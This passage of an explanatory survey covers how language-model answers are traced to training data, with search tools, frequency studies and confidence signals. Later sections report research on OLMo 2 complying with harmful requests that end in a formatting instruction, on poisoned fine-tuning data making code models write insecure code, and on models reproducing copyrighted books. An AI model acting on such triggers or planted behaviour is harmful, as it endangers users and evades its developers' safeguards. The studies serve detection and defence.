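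*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. This made it possible to index 46 terabytes, including three months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training corpora are drawn. However, the compression makes counting slower. A short string takes up to 0.4 seconds to count, and a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

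### Matching a whole answer with OLMoTrace

Both engines require the user to know what to search for. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, starts from a model's answer instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing sentence boundaries.
2. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 of them for a typical answer of 458 tokens.
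3. It retrieves up to ten document extracts that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and answer together as the search terms.

The first three steps are the slow part and take 4.46 seconds on average. The search covers all 3.2 billion documents that Ai2 used to train one of its OLMo 2 models, including the fine-tuning data.

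OLMoTrace shows examples but does not give a count. If a passage appears in more than ten places, the tool picks ten at random, so a user can't tell 11 matches from 11,000.

If an answer says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool displays training documents with those words, often with a link to the original web page, which is useful for checking facts. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the tool's lead developer, notes that if a model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", the matching page may be about somebody else. The ranking step pushes such pages down, but only partly. When another language model rated relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82.

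OLMoTrace can also miss the right document. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the verbatim match, leaving short fragments that many files share. For extracts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

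### How accuracy rises with frequency

If counts are informative about answers, models should do better on facts that appear more often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this early on for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its main name and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

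Questions about rare facts don't appear to be harder in themselves. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents in the training corpus. Retraining a model without the relevant documents also lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the link between document count and accuracy is causal.

Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. Ten matches therefore probably include only three or four documents that state the answer.

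*From Data to Knowledge* gives a finer picture of the rare end. Its researchers trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both names in a fact. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of matching sentences, and $\alpha$ measures how efficiently a model learns from them. The curve gives these values for the least and most efficient models:

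| Matching sentences | GPT-2 type, 209M ($\alpha = 0.084$) | Llama type, 360M ($\alpha = 0.120$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% |
| 5 | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

For the Llama-type model, the first matching sentence adds 7 percentage points and the tenth adds less than one. Most facts with one to ten matching sentences remain unlearned.

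The curve starts at 12% because a model can guess among the options or work the answer out from related text, and because the count misses some sentences that state the fact. If facts with one match are otherwise like facts with none, the model would still score about 12 of the 19 points without the matching sentence. So when the count is one and the answer is right, the model would probably have been right without that sentence. This conclusion applies to multiple-choice questions, and it would be much weaker for questions that ask for something like a birth date, where guessing rarely works.

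The curve fits common facts poorly. The Llama-type model got 85% right on facts with at least 1,024 matches, well above the curve. The figures for rare facts are fitted values, not direct measurements, so they are a rough guide.

*LMEnt* used questions without answer options, which leave less room for guessing. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 66% of questions correctly when the two names appeared together often in its training data, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concerned rare facts.

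*LMEnt* also compares snapshots of this model taken 20,000 training steps apart. Of the facts whose names appeared together in one to ten chunks of text between two snapshots, the model learned 8%. Of those whose names appeared together in more than 1,000 chunks, it forgot 5.2%, although it also learned more of these. The counts cover only the text between the two snapshots, so some of the "rare" facts may have appeared earlier too.

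The two studies found different effects of model size. In *From Data to Knowledge*, larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on facts with 128 matches or fewer. In *LMEnt*, larger models did better on facts with at least 100 chunks but hardly any better on rarer ones. The tests may explain the difference, since a slight preference for the right answer is enough in a multiple-choice question but not when the model has to produce the name itself.

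### Matches without the claim, and claims without a match

Search terms can be too narrow or too broad. A page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them only "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for the full name would miss it. Adding "Buffalo" as another search term brings in pages about the city and the animal.

*LMEnt* labels the entities in Wikipedia using hyperlinks and software that works out what names and pronouns refer to. Over 97% of the chunks retrieved with these labels mentioned the right entity. As the number of results grew, this share fell to 84% for searches on the exact standard name and to 27% for searches that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. In a test on 1,000 entities, the labels found more correct chunks than string search for 66–80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search.

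Pages that use different names for the same subject may not belong in the same count. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models the same question using different names for a subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs.

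Accuracy was associated with how often the exact name in the question appeared in the corpus, and often also with how often the person appeared under any name. Pages that use another name therefore seem to provide some support, but less than their number suggests. The same is true of translations, which a string search usually misses. Oji and colleagues found that English text supported some answers in Persian, mostly about famous subjects.

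### From 40 pages to two sources

Suppose a search for the painter's name near "Leeds" returns 40 pages. Someone who reads them all might find the following (the numbers are invented):

| What the reader finds | Pages removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| All matches | – | 40 |
| Pages that don't give Leeds as the birthplace, such as a notice for an exhibition there | 12 | 28 |
| Exact copies of other pages | 9 | 19 |
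| Near-copies with different menus or advertisements | 8 | 11 |
| Rewritten versions of one encyclopedia entry | 9 | 2 |

The remaining pages are the encyclopedia entry and a transcript of a parish register. The nine rewrites share almost no phrases with the entry, but they all repeat its misprint of the painter's birth year. The register has a different year, which suggests that the encyclopedia's editors didn't copy from it.

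If the register and the encyclopedia each have an independent one in ten chance of naming the wrong town, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. Treating the 28 pages as independent would put it at one in $10^{28}$. Even one in a hundred is too low if the register and the encyclopedia both relied on the same mistaken record outside the corpus.

The count can also be too low. The search would miss a Russian biography that spells both names in Cyrillic, and a long English article that gives the painter's name once, several paragraphs before the words "he was born in Leeds".

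Two is the right number for judging how good the evidence for Leeds is, but not for judging how easily a change to the training data would change the answer, because a model learns from copies too. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites research by Shilov and colleagues in which each near-copy added 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. At that rate, the eight near-copies would count for about as much as six exact ones. Removing the answer from the model might require deleting most of the 28 pages, and perhaps some of the other 12.

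### What deduplication can correct

Developers remove many duplicates from a corpus before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Models they trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages a tenth as often as models trained on the original text.

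The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of deduplication. The developers first remove exact copies by comparing a short code computed from each document's content. They then look for pairs of documents that share many short sequences of tokens. For each pair, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and drop one if the two are similar enough.

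This would probably catch the 17 exact copies and near-copies in the Leeds example, but it would miss the nine rewrites, because every step compares wording rather than claims. It would also miss a single copied sentence in an otherwise original article. The developer who deduplicated web text for Ai2's OLMo 3 removed 14% of a dataset already cleared of exact copies by looking for repeated strings of 500 characters, but a sentence that gives a birthplace is far shorter than 500 characters.

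Deduplication doesn't identify which document is the original. The Beam developers keep whichever document comes from a preferred source or has the higher quality rating, so the surviving page may be a copy of the deleted one. They also accept that they will occasionally delete pages that are not copies.

Some copies remain in a training corpus even after developers try to remove them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested models trained on deduplicated versions of C4. Deduplication reduced memorization of text that had appeared up to about 100 times in the original corpus. It didn't help with text repeated more often, and passages with at least 408 repeats were still markedly easier to extract. This is probably because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in several ways, and no single definition covers every copy.

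The amount of support found for an answer depends on which version of the corpus is searched. The raw web crawl contains copies that the model never saw. The deduplicated version is a better guide to what the model learned from, but counting its pages still doesn't give the number of independent sources.

### Available, but not necessarily used

Even a perfect count shows only what was available to the model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that, across 215 countries and territories, the number of mentions in the corpus behind OLMo 2 correlates with land area at 0.62 (both on a logarithmic scale). A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore often be right by picking the one mentioned more often. A search would still find many pages that state the two areas, and they would look like strong support for the answer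 even though it didn't depend on them.

The opposite also happens. After Nadkarni and colleagues' deletions, a search of the edited text for both names would have found nothing, yet the models still learned many of the facts.

Counts are most informative for arbitrary facts in a fully searchable corpus. If only one page gives a minor painter's exact date of birth, and the model reproduces the date, the model very probably learned it from that page. A count of 180 pages for Leeds is harder to interpret, because it can't show how many of those pages the model learned from, or which ones.

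### Which models' training data can be searched

Few widely used models allow a count of this kind. Nishida and colleagues divide models into three groups, and the division is a good guide to what a search can show:

- Transparent models come with their training data. Examples are Pythia and OLMo 2. The infini-gram service has indexes for the full training data of two OLMo 2 models, and for the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia.
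- Open-weight models, such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, can be downloaded, but their developers have published little about the training data.
- Proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, are available only through the company's own service.

DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, reports that Ai2 has connected OLMo 3 to OLMoTrace, but the infini-gram service doesn't list an index for the model. Publishing a dataset doesn't always make it searchable, because the ordinary search function on the site where most developers publish doesn't work for collections of many terabytes.

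Researchers who can't query a model's training data have to search a substitute corpus. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used word counts from Dolma, an open corpus, for models including Llama, and stated that the models' own training data couldn't be queried.

There is some support for using counts from one corpus to estimate how questions would rank in another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. But the counts themselves can differ a lot. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, according to infini-gram's documentation, and 3,202,538 times in DCLM, a corpus about three times as large, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*.

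The correlations also come mostly from questions with hundreds or thousands of relevant documents, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped the questions that had none. A substitute corpus can therefore show that a fact is common on the web, in which case a model trained on web text has very likely seen it many times. The substitute is much less useful for a fact that appears on one page, because that page may be in Dolma but not in Llama's training data, or the reverse.

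## What a model's own behaviour reveals about its support

Users of most commercial models can't search the training data or compute gradients, so they can only ask questions and look at the answers. Researchers have studied several signals in those answers, mostly to predict whether an answer is correct. A signal can predict correctness without showing how many training documents the answer depends on.

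### The probability of the answer

Some services report the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. A higher probability doesn't always mean that more documents support the answer. In the Leeds tally, the answer got a higher probability when one document supported it and none contradicted it than when 180 out of 200 documents supported it.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested how closely models' answers match a tally of this kind. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched the Pile, the corpus those models were trained on. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that contained both a phrase from the question and the correct answer, and divided by the number of times the phrase appeared. They compared this ratio with the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

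For the type of phrase that worked best, the rank correlation was a little above 0.35. If both quantities roughly follow bell curves, then of two questions, the one with the higher probability also has the larger share about 62% of the time. There was no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics. The study measured a form of support by counting matches rather than by deleting documents.

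The signal seems to fail where support is thinnest. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models three types of question and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer. Wikipedia was a substitute for the models' unpublished training data. The correlations below allow for how well known each name is:

| Question | Correlation between probability and count, by model | Median articles naming both (ChatGPT's correct answers) |
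|---|---|---|
| Who performed a song | 0.36 to 0.61 | 17 |
| Who directed a film | 0.17 to 0.60 | 9 |
| Where a basketball player was born | −0.04 to 0.19 | 3 |

The result on birthplaces is weak partly because nearly all the counts are tiny, so they hardly vary. But this low range is where a user would most like to distinguish one document from several.

Wrong answers can also have high probabilities, averaging 0.765 across all the models and questions. About 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were better-known names than the right one, and some named a person closely connected with the subject, such as a film's producer instead of its director. When ChatGPT was wrong about a song, the probability of its answer still rose with the number of articles that mentioned both the song and the wrong performer (correlation 0.66). A confident answer can therefore draw on many documents even if none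 of them states it.

The probability a model gives a name also reflects how familiar the name is in general. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the probabilities 22 models gave to names without any question attached correlated with the names' Wikipedia page views at 0.70 on average. A model may favor "London" as a birthplace partly because "London" is a common word.

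Probability is a better guide to correctness. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from RedPajama models and tried to tell them apart. On trivia questions, a simple classifier that used only the answer's probability classified 77.3% of answers correctly. Adding phrase counts from the models' training corpus and the probability of the question's wording raised this to 78.1%. The gain was larger on another set of questions, but those results varied widely between runs.

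None of these studies deleted training data to see whether the answers changed. Yang and colleagues did that with text classifiers, and some confident predictions flipped after a small number of deletions.

If a service reports probabilities for text the user supplies, a user who suspects that a particular page is behind an answer can also test whether the model trained on that page. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it trained on. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compared passages after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 exposures and found that repetition made them steadily easier to distinguish from unseen text. A page that appeared once is therefore hard to detect. Detecting it would show only that the model trained on the page, not that the answer depends on it.

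### Agreement across repeated samples

Users who can't see probabilities can ask the same question several times in separate conversations. The usual measure of how much the answers vary is semantic entropy. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Leeds" and "He was born in Leeds" count as the same. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1:

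$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

$K$ is the number of samples and $p_c$ is the share of them in group $c$. Ten samples that all name Leeds have an entropy of 0. Eight for Leeds and two for York give 0.22, and ten different towns give 1.

Low entropy is not a sign of broad support, because agreement among samples depends on competing claims as well as on the amount of support. Under the tally, a model with one unopposed document would name Leeds in all ten samples. A model with 180 of 200 documents in agreement would do so only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Perfect agreement would then be slight evidence for the single document. Real models rarely become so certain of a fact after one exposure, so this comparison exaggerates the effect.

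Repeated sampling is more useful for detecting answers with no direct support. If a model has never seen a person's birthday and picks a date at random, ten samples will probably give many different dates. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this on a family of Polish language models, using questions about well-known and invented subjects. Semantic entropy from five samples separated the two kinds of question with a score of 0.71–0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A signal computed from the model's internal states scored 0.94–0.98, but it requires access to those states. Semantic entropy did better than the internal signal at separating right answers from wrong ones.

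Entropy was also high for real subjects that the models hadn't learned about. Scattered answers therefore don't show whether a fact was missing from the training data or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it.

Training after pretraining can change how much the samples agree. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model is right most often if it always gives its best guess, even when that guess has only a 60% chance of being correct. A model tuned for accuracy could therefore name Leeds in every sample, whether 180 of the 200 documents support it or only 101.

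Two DeepSeek models show how large such changes can be. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of many categories, such as trees or cheeses, usually eight times per category. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Both models come from the same pretrained base, but DeepSeek trained v3.2 further and used a new reinforcement learning method.

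### Agreement across rewordings

A model that gives the same answer to many versions of a question has probably learned the fact in a flexible form. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can happen when the training text is varied, even if it all comes from one source.

Agreement across rewordings is also a poor guide to correctness, at least in its simplest form. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compared several ways to estimate a model's confidence in facts. Two of them measured how much the model's answers to reworded questions agreed, and both were badly calibrated and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

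Developers can also train models directly for this agreement. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generated difficult paraphrases of factual questions and trained models on them. The models became more consistent, mainly on questions they could already answer, but learned few new facts. A newer version of a chatbot could therefore pass a rewording test that its predecessor failed, even if no more documents support the answer.

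In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models trained on the Pile did about equally well on original and paraphrased questions about cause and effect, and on items from the Pile and newer ones. Better scores on the exact wording they trained on might have been a sign of memorized text. But many of these models were close to guessing, which left little room for a difference.

### Stated confidence

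The easiest test is to ask the model how sure it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match answers to the ages of their authors and report their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied, so it gave almost no information about individual answers. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the models, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

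Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, but *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found much the same on science questions. Models tuned to follow instructions kept giving the same few high confidence scores, which were unrelated to accuracy.

Both studies measured correctness. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) investigated which training text influences the confidence a model states. For each question, they used keyword search to find ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then used gradient similarity to estimate which documents had more influence on the score the model gave.

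Documents about the subject had more influence in 59% of the comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but in only about 44% for the 13-billion-parameter version. If these estimates are right, the larger model's confidence was influenced more by text about expressing confidence than by text about the subject. The evidence is tentative, because gradient similarity did poorly in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, and Xia and colleagues warn that individual scores are noisy.

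### Agreement between different models

Parikh's census shows why checking one chatbot's answer against another's can tell you less than it seems to. The prompts were as simple as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Hundreds of answers would have been acceptable, but 95% were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

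The models' agreement had little to do with how common the words were. Across categories, the leading answer's share had a correlation of only 0.08 with that word's frequency in a large collection of texts. The leading answer was the most frequent of the words given in only 14 categories. It averaged 63% of the total, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among those words in proportion to frequency. Within categories, however, more common words tended to get somewhat more answers (an average correlation of 0.30).

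The census shows that models can agree almost unanimously without a comparable pattern in word frequency, but it does not directly test support. The frequencies came from a general word list, not the models' own training data, and how often "oak" appears is different from how many documents present an oak as a typical tree. The questions also had no single correct answer.

Some of the agreement comes from fine-tuning. Parikh sampled OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer in the census rose from 23% after pretraining to 54% after fine-tuning on example responses. The pretrained model never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after that fine-tuning it picked it in 27 of 198. The word appeared in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and Parikh doesn't claim those examples caused the change. For many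 categories, the pretrained model already ranked the common answer first.

Answers from models trained on overlapping data are not independent evidence. If three chatbots learned the painter's birthplace from the same encyclopedia entry, their agreement adds no evidence that the entry is right. Models also train on text that other models wrote, which can spread a mistake from one developer's models to another's. Parikh concludes that consulting three assistants amounts to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

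Agreement between models can still help rule out an accident of one training run, since each model had its own starting weights and data order. Disagreement may be more informative, because it suggests at least one model lacks strong support for its answer. But even the models that depart from the most common answer often give the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were "mustard".

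### Whether a model can report its own sources

A model might at least be able to estimate how often its training data mentioned a subject. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They randomly sampled 5,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, and counted each name's mentions in the 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of two OLMo models. For each type, they kept the 200 names with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They then prompted the models to judge the popularity of these 2,000 names.

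The larger model's judgments correlated well with the counts, at 0.75 when it rated each name separately and 0.80 when it compared names in pairs. But a model would also score 0.75 if it separated the famous names from the obscure ones perfectly and ranked names at random within each group. Among the obscure names alone, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.31. A model's judgments can therefore identify a painter as obscure, but they are much less reliable for determining which of two obscure painters had more coverage. The counts also include every mention of a name, rather than only the documents that support a particular fact.

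*Did the Model Use That?* tested whether eleven frontier models could report when information in the prompt had changed their answers. It did not test the influence of training data. A user suggests an answer, and the model reports whether its answer depended on the suggestion. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Nine models reported an influence in at most 31% of the cases where the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini reported an influence in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

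Training improved these reports. The researchers removed the suggestion to see which answers depended on it, corrected the model's statements to match, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected statements. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Fine-tuning on statements shuffled between examples left accuracy at chance, so the model had learned more than the format of a correct report.

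This method would be hard to apply to training data. It needs thousands of comparisons, and properly removing a document for each one means retraining the model, whereas removing a suggestion only takes a new prompt. Learning to report the influence of suggestions also might not, by itself, teach a model to report the influence of training data. Models trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other information in the prompt.

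Developers can instead train models to cite documents from pretraining, as Khalifa and colleagues did with invented biographies. Huang and colleagues' method, Active Indexing, adds exercises that link facts to document identifiers in both directions. It improved citation precision and recall by up to 32 percentage points over training that only attached identifiers to the text, and adding more exercises improved them further.

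These scores measure whether the cited documents support the answer, so a model that cites one accurate page about the painter would score well whether that page was its only source or one of 180.

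## Outputs traced to a few sources in real systems

A model's account of its own sources is unreliable, so people have to investigate to find them, and they usually do so because someone noticed a strange or harmful output. Neither a correct answer that rests on one parish register nor a wrong but plausible birth year gives anyone a reason to investigate. Traced cases therefore show that an output can come from a few sources, but not how often this happens. They also overrepresent distinctive outputs, because a nonsense phrase is much easier to trace than the word "Leeds".

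### A nonsense phrase from old scans

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique (the real one is scanning electron microscopy). According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a journal article in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined the words.

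*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two papers from the 1950s. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

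Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. After comparing what was known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, the public web archive.

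GPT-3 could have learned the phrase only from the two scans, the two Iranian papers and perhaps a few other documents. OpenAI released the model in 2020, and the phrase became more common in papers only during the 2020s. The training data may have contained many copies of each document, however. Later models could also have learned the phrase from newer papers and from news articles about the error.

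GPT-3 very likely learned the phrase from its training data, since a model would hardly invent the same nonsense consistently. The evidence linking the phrase to the scans is weaker, because nobody retrained the model without them and outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data. The model could have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers alone. GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2 model, so it may have retained a rare phrase that a smaller model would not have.

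The link to Common Crawl is uncertain too, because developers discard much of the archive before training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of automatically generated nonsense. Two crawls had captured 36 of these pages, but only one of the pages appeared in the matching parts of FineWeb, a training corpus built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's language filter had classified that page as English with a confidence of 0.985. Journal articles probably pass the filters more often than such pages.

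Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reported that the tests had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The AI Incident Database lists contamination from Common Crawl only as a possible cause, which fits the evidence better.

The phrase did not necessarily get into the papers through AI models. A Retraction Watch reader pointed to a paper from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, that has the phrase in its online abstract. Machine translation from Farsi could have produced the phrase there, without a language model that had learned it from a scan.

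### Harmful answers from mislabeled preferences

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) could test their explanation by retraining OLMo 2, because Ai2 publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. They studied the stage in which Ai2 trained the model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the model favor responses like the accepted one. To build the 378,341 pairs, Ai2 collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, the highest-graded response became the accepted one.

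After the preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 requests of this kind, 7.63% of its responses were harmful. Before the preference training, the model almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without the instruction.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the behavior to training pairs in four steps:

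1. They collected 150 prompts that triggered the behavior, each with a harmful and a harmless response. They ran both responses through the earlier version of the model and recorded the difference between its internal states.
2. They averaged the 150 differences to get a single direction that represents the behavior.
3. For each training pair, they calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and the rejected response.
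4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the direction of the behavior.

The pairs at the top were mostly harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused, so the labels were the wrong way round. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model, either without the top-ranked pairs or with their labels switched. They did the same with pairs chosen in other ways. The share of harmful responses was:

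| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 4.96% |
| Internal states | 5.13% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 1.66% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 3.73% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the internal-state method cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%. But switching 30,000 random pairs cut harmful responses by 35%, so part of the 78% probably comes from disrupting the preference training in general. Switching also lowered scores on a mathematics test by about 4 percentage points, whether or not the pairs were random. Removal is the cleaner test because removing random pairs cut harmful responses by only 13%, and removing the top-ranked pairs did not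 measurably harm mathematics or instruction following.

This is firm evidence that the mislabeled pairs caused much of the behavior. Seed noise can't easily explain the drop in the harmful rate to 2.86%. Three models retrained after removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs had harmful rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, a much smaller spread than that drop. The remaining harmful responses could come from mislabeled pairs that the ranking missed or from something the model learned earlier. The study covers only one behavior in one family of models.

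The behavior did not rest on a few training examples. Even with the best ranking at that size, removing 3,000 pairs, under 1% of the data, left nearly half of the harmful responses. The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, though many may have been irrelevant. Nobody searched for the smallest set that would remove the behavior.

The pairs came from far fewer sources. A single automated grading procedure had chosen all the accepted responses, and a few of the 20 source models had written a disproportionate share of the harmful ones. Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2 without any data from the four most overrepresented models. Harmful responses fell by 57% to 85%, depending on the ranking they used to pick the four. The retraining also left out many harmless pairs, so the result doesn't isolate the examples responsible. But it suggests that a developer might find the problem faster by checking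 which models wrote the data than by checking the pairs one at a time.

### Insecure code from planted examples

Code completion models write the next lines of a program. An attacker who slips examples into the fine-tuning data can make such a model write insecure code in certain situations. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for finding those examples after a user reports an insecure completion. The researchers tested it in a controlled setting, not on a real attack. They planted the examples themselves, so they knew which ones CodeTracer should find.

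The researchers fine-tuned a model on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 planted examples (140 for one type of attack). CodeTracer first has another language model, GPT-4.1, describe what is unsafe about the reported completion. It then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code and has GPT-4.1 judge whether each one contains the same unsafe behavior.

Across eight types of attack and three types of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted examples. The ten other methods in the comparison usually missed more than half.

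In one case, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That is only 0.05%, but there were just 20 planted examples to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A developer could check the 60 flagged files by hand, but a flag alone doesn't prove that a file was planted.

After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. This is good evidence that those files included the cause. The result doesn't show how many of the 20 planted examples the insecure completion needed, or whether removing just one of them would have mattered.

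CodeTracer looks for similar code rather than for causes. Insecure code is common in public repositories, so a model may have learned to write it during pretraining. Similar files in the fine-tuning data would then be wrongly identified as the source. The test avoided this problem because Gao and colleagues assumed that the pretrained model was clean and started from completions that the planted examples had triggered. In a real incident, investigators wouldn't know in advance whether the model was clean or whether planted examples had triggered the completions.

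In two further tests closer to real conditions, CodeTracer still found the planted examples among 8 million clean files, and it picked out the right group when the data contained examples from four attacks, only one of which had triggered the completion. However, it requires access to the fine-tuning data and relies on honest reports. Someone who fabricates an insecure completion could lead CodeTracer to flag clean files, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a human review the reports.

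### Books that models can reproduce

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages of a novel. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and the longest continuous passages were more than 460 words long.

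The percentages combine words from many responses, so they don't mean that a model recited most of a book in one go. The researchers sampled 100 responses for each passage of 300–500 words. They counted a word as reproduced if any response contained it within a run of at least five words that matched the book, after discarding matches with the summary. When the models had trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels, they reproduced an average of 49% of the words in books by other authors. But 77% of those words came from runs of five to nine words, and under 6% came from runs of at least 50.

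Some of the short runs are probably common phrases. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7%, with no run longer than 26 words. But common phrases can't explain the most extreme results, such as the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproducing 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

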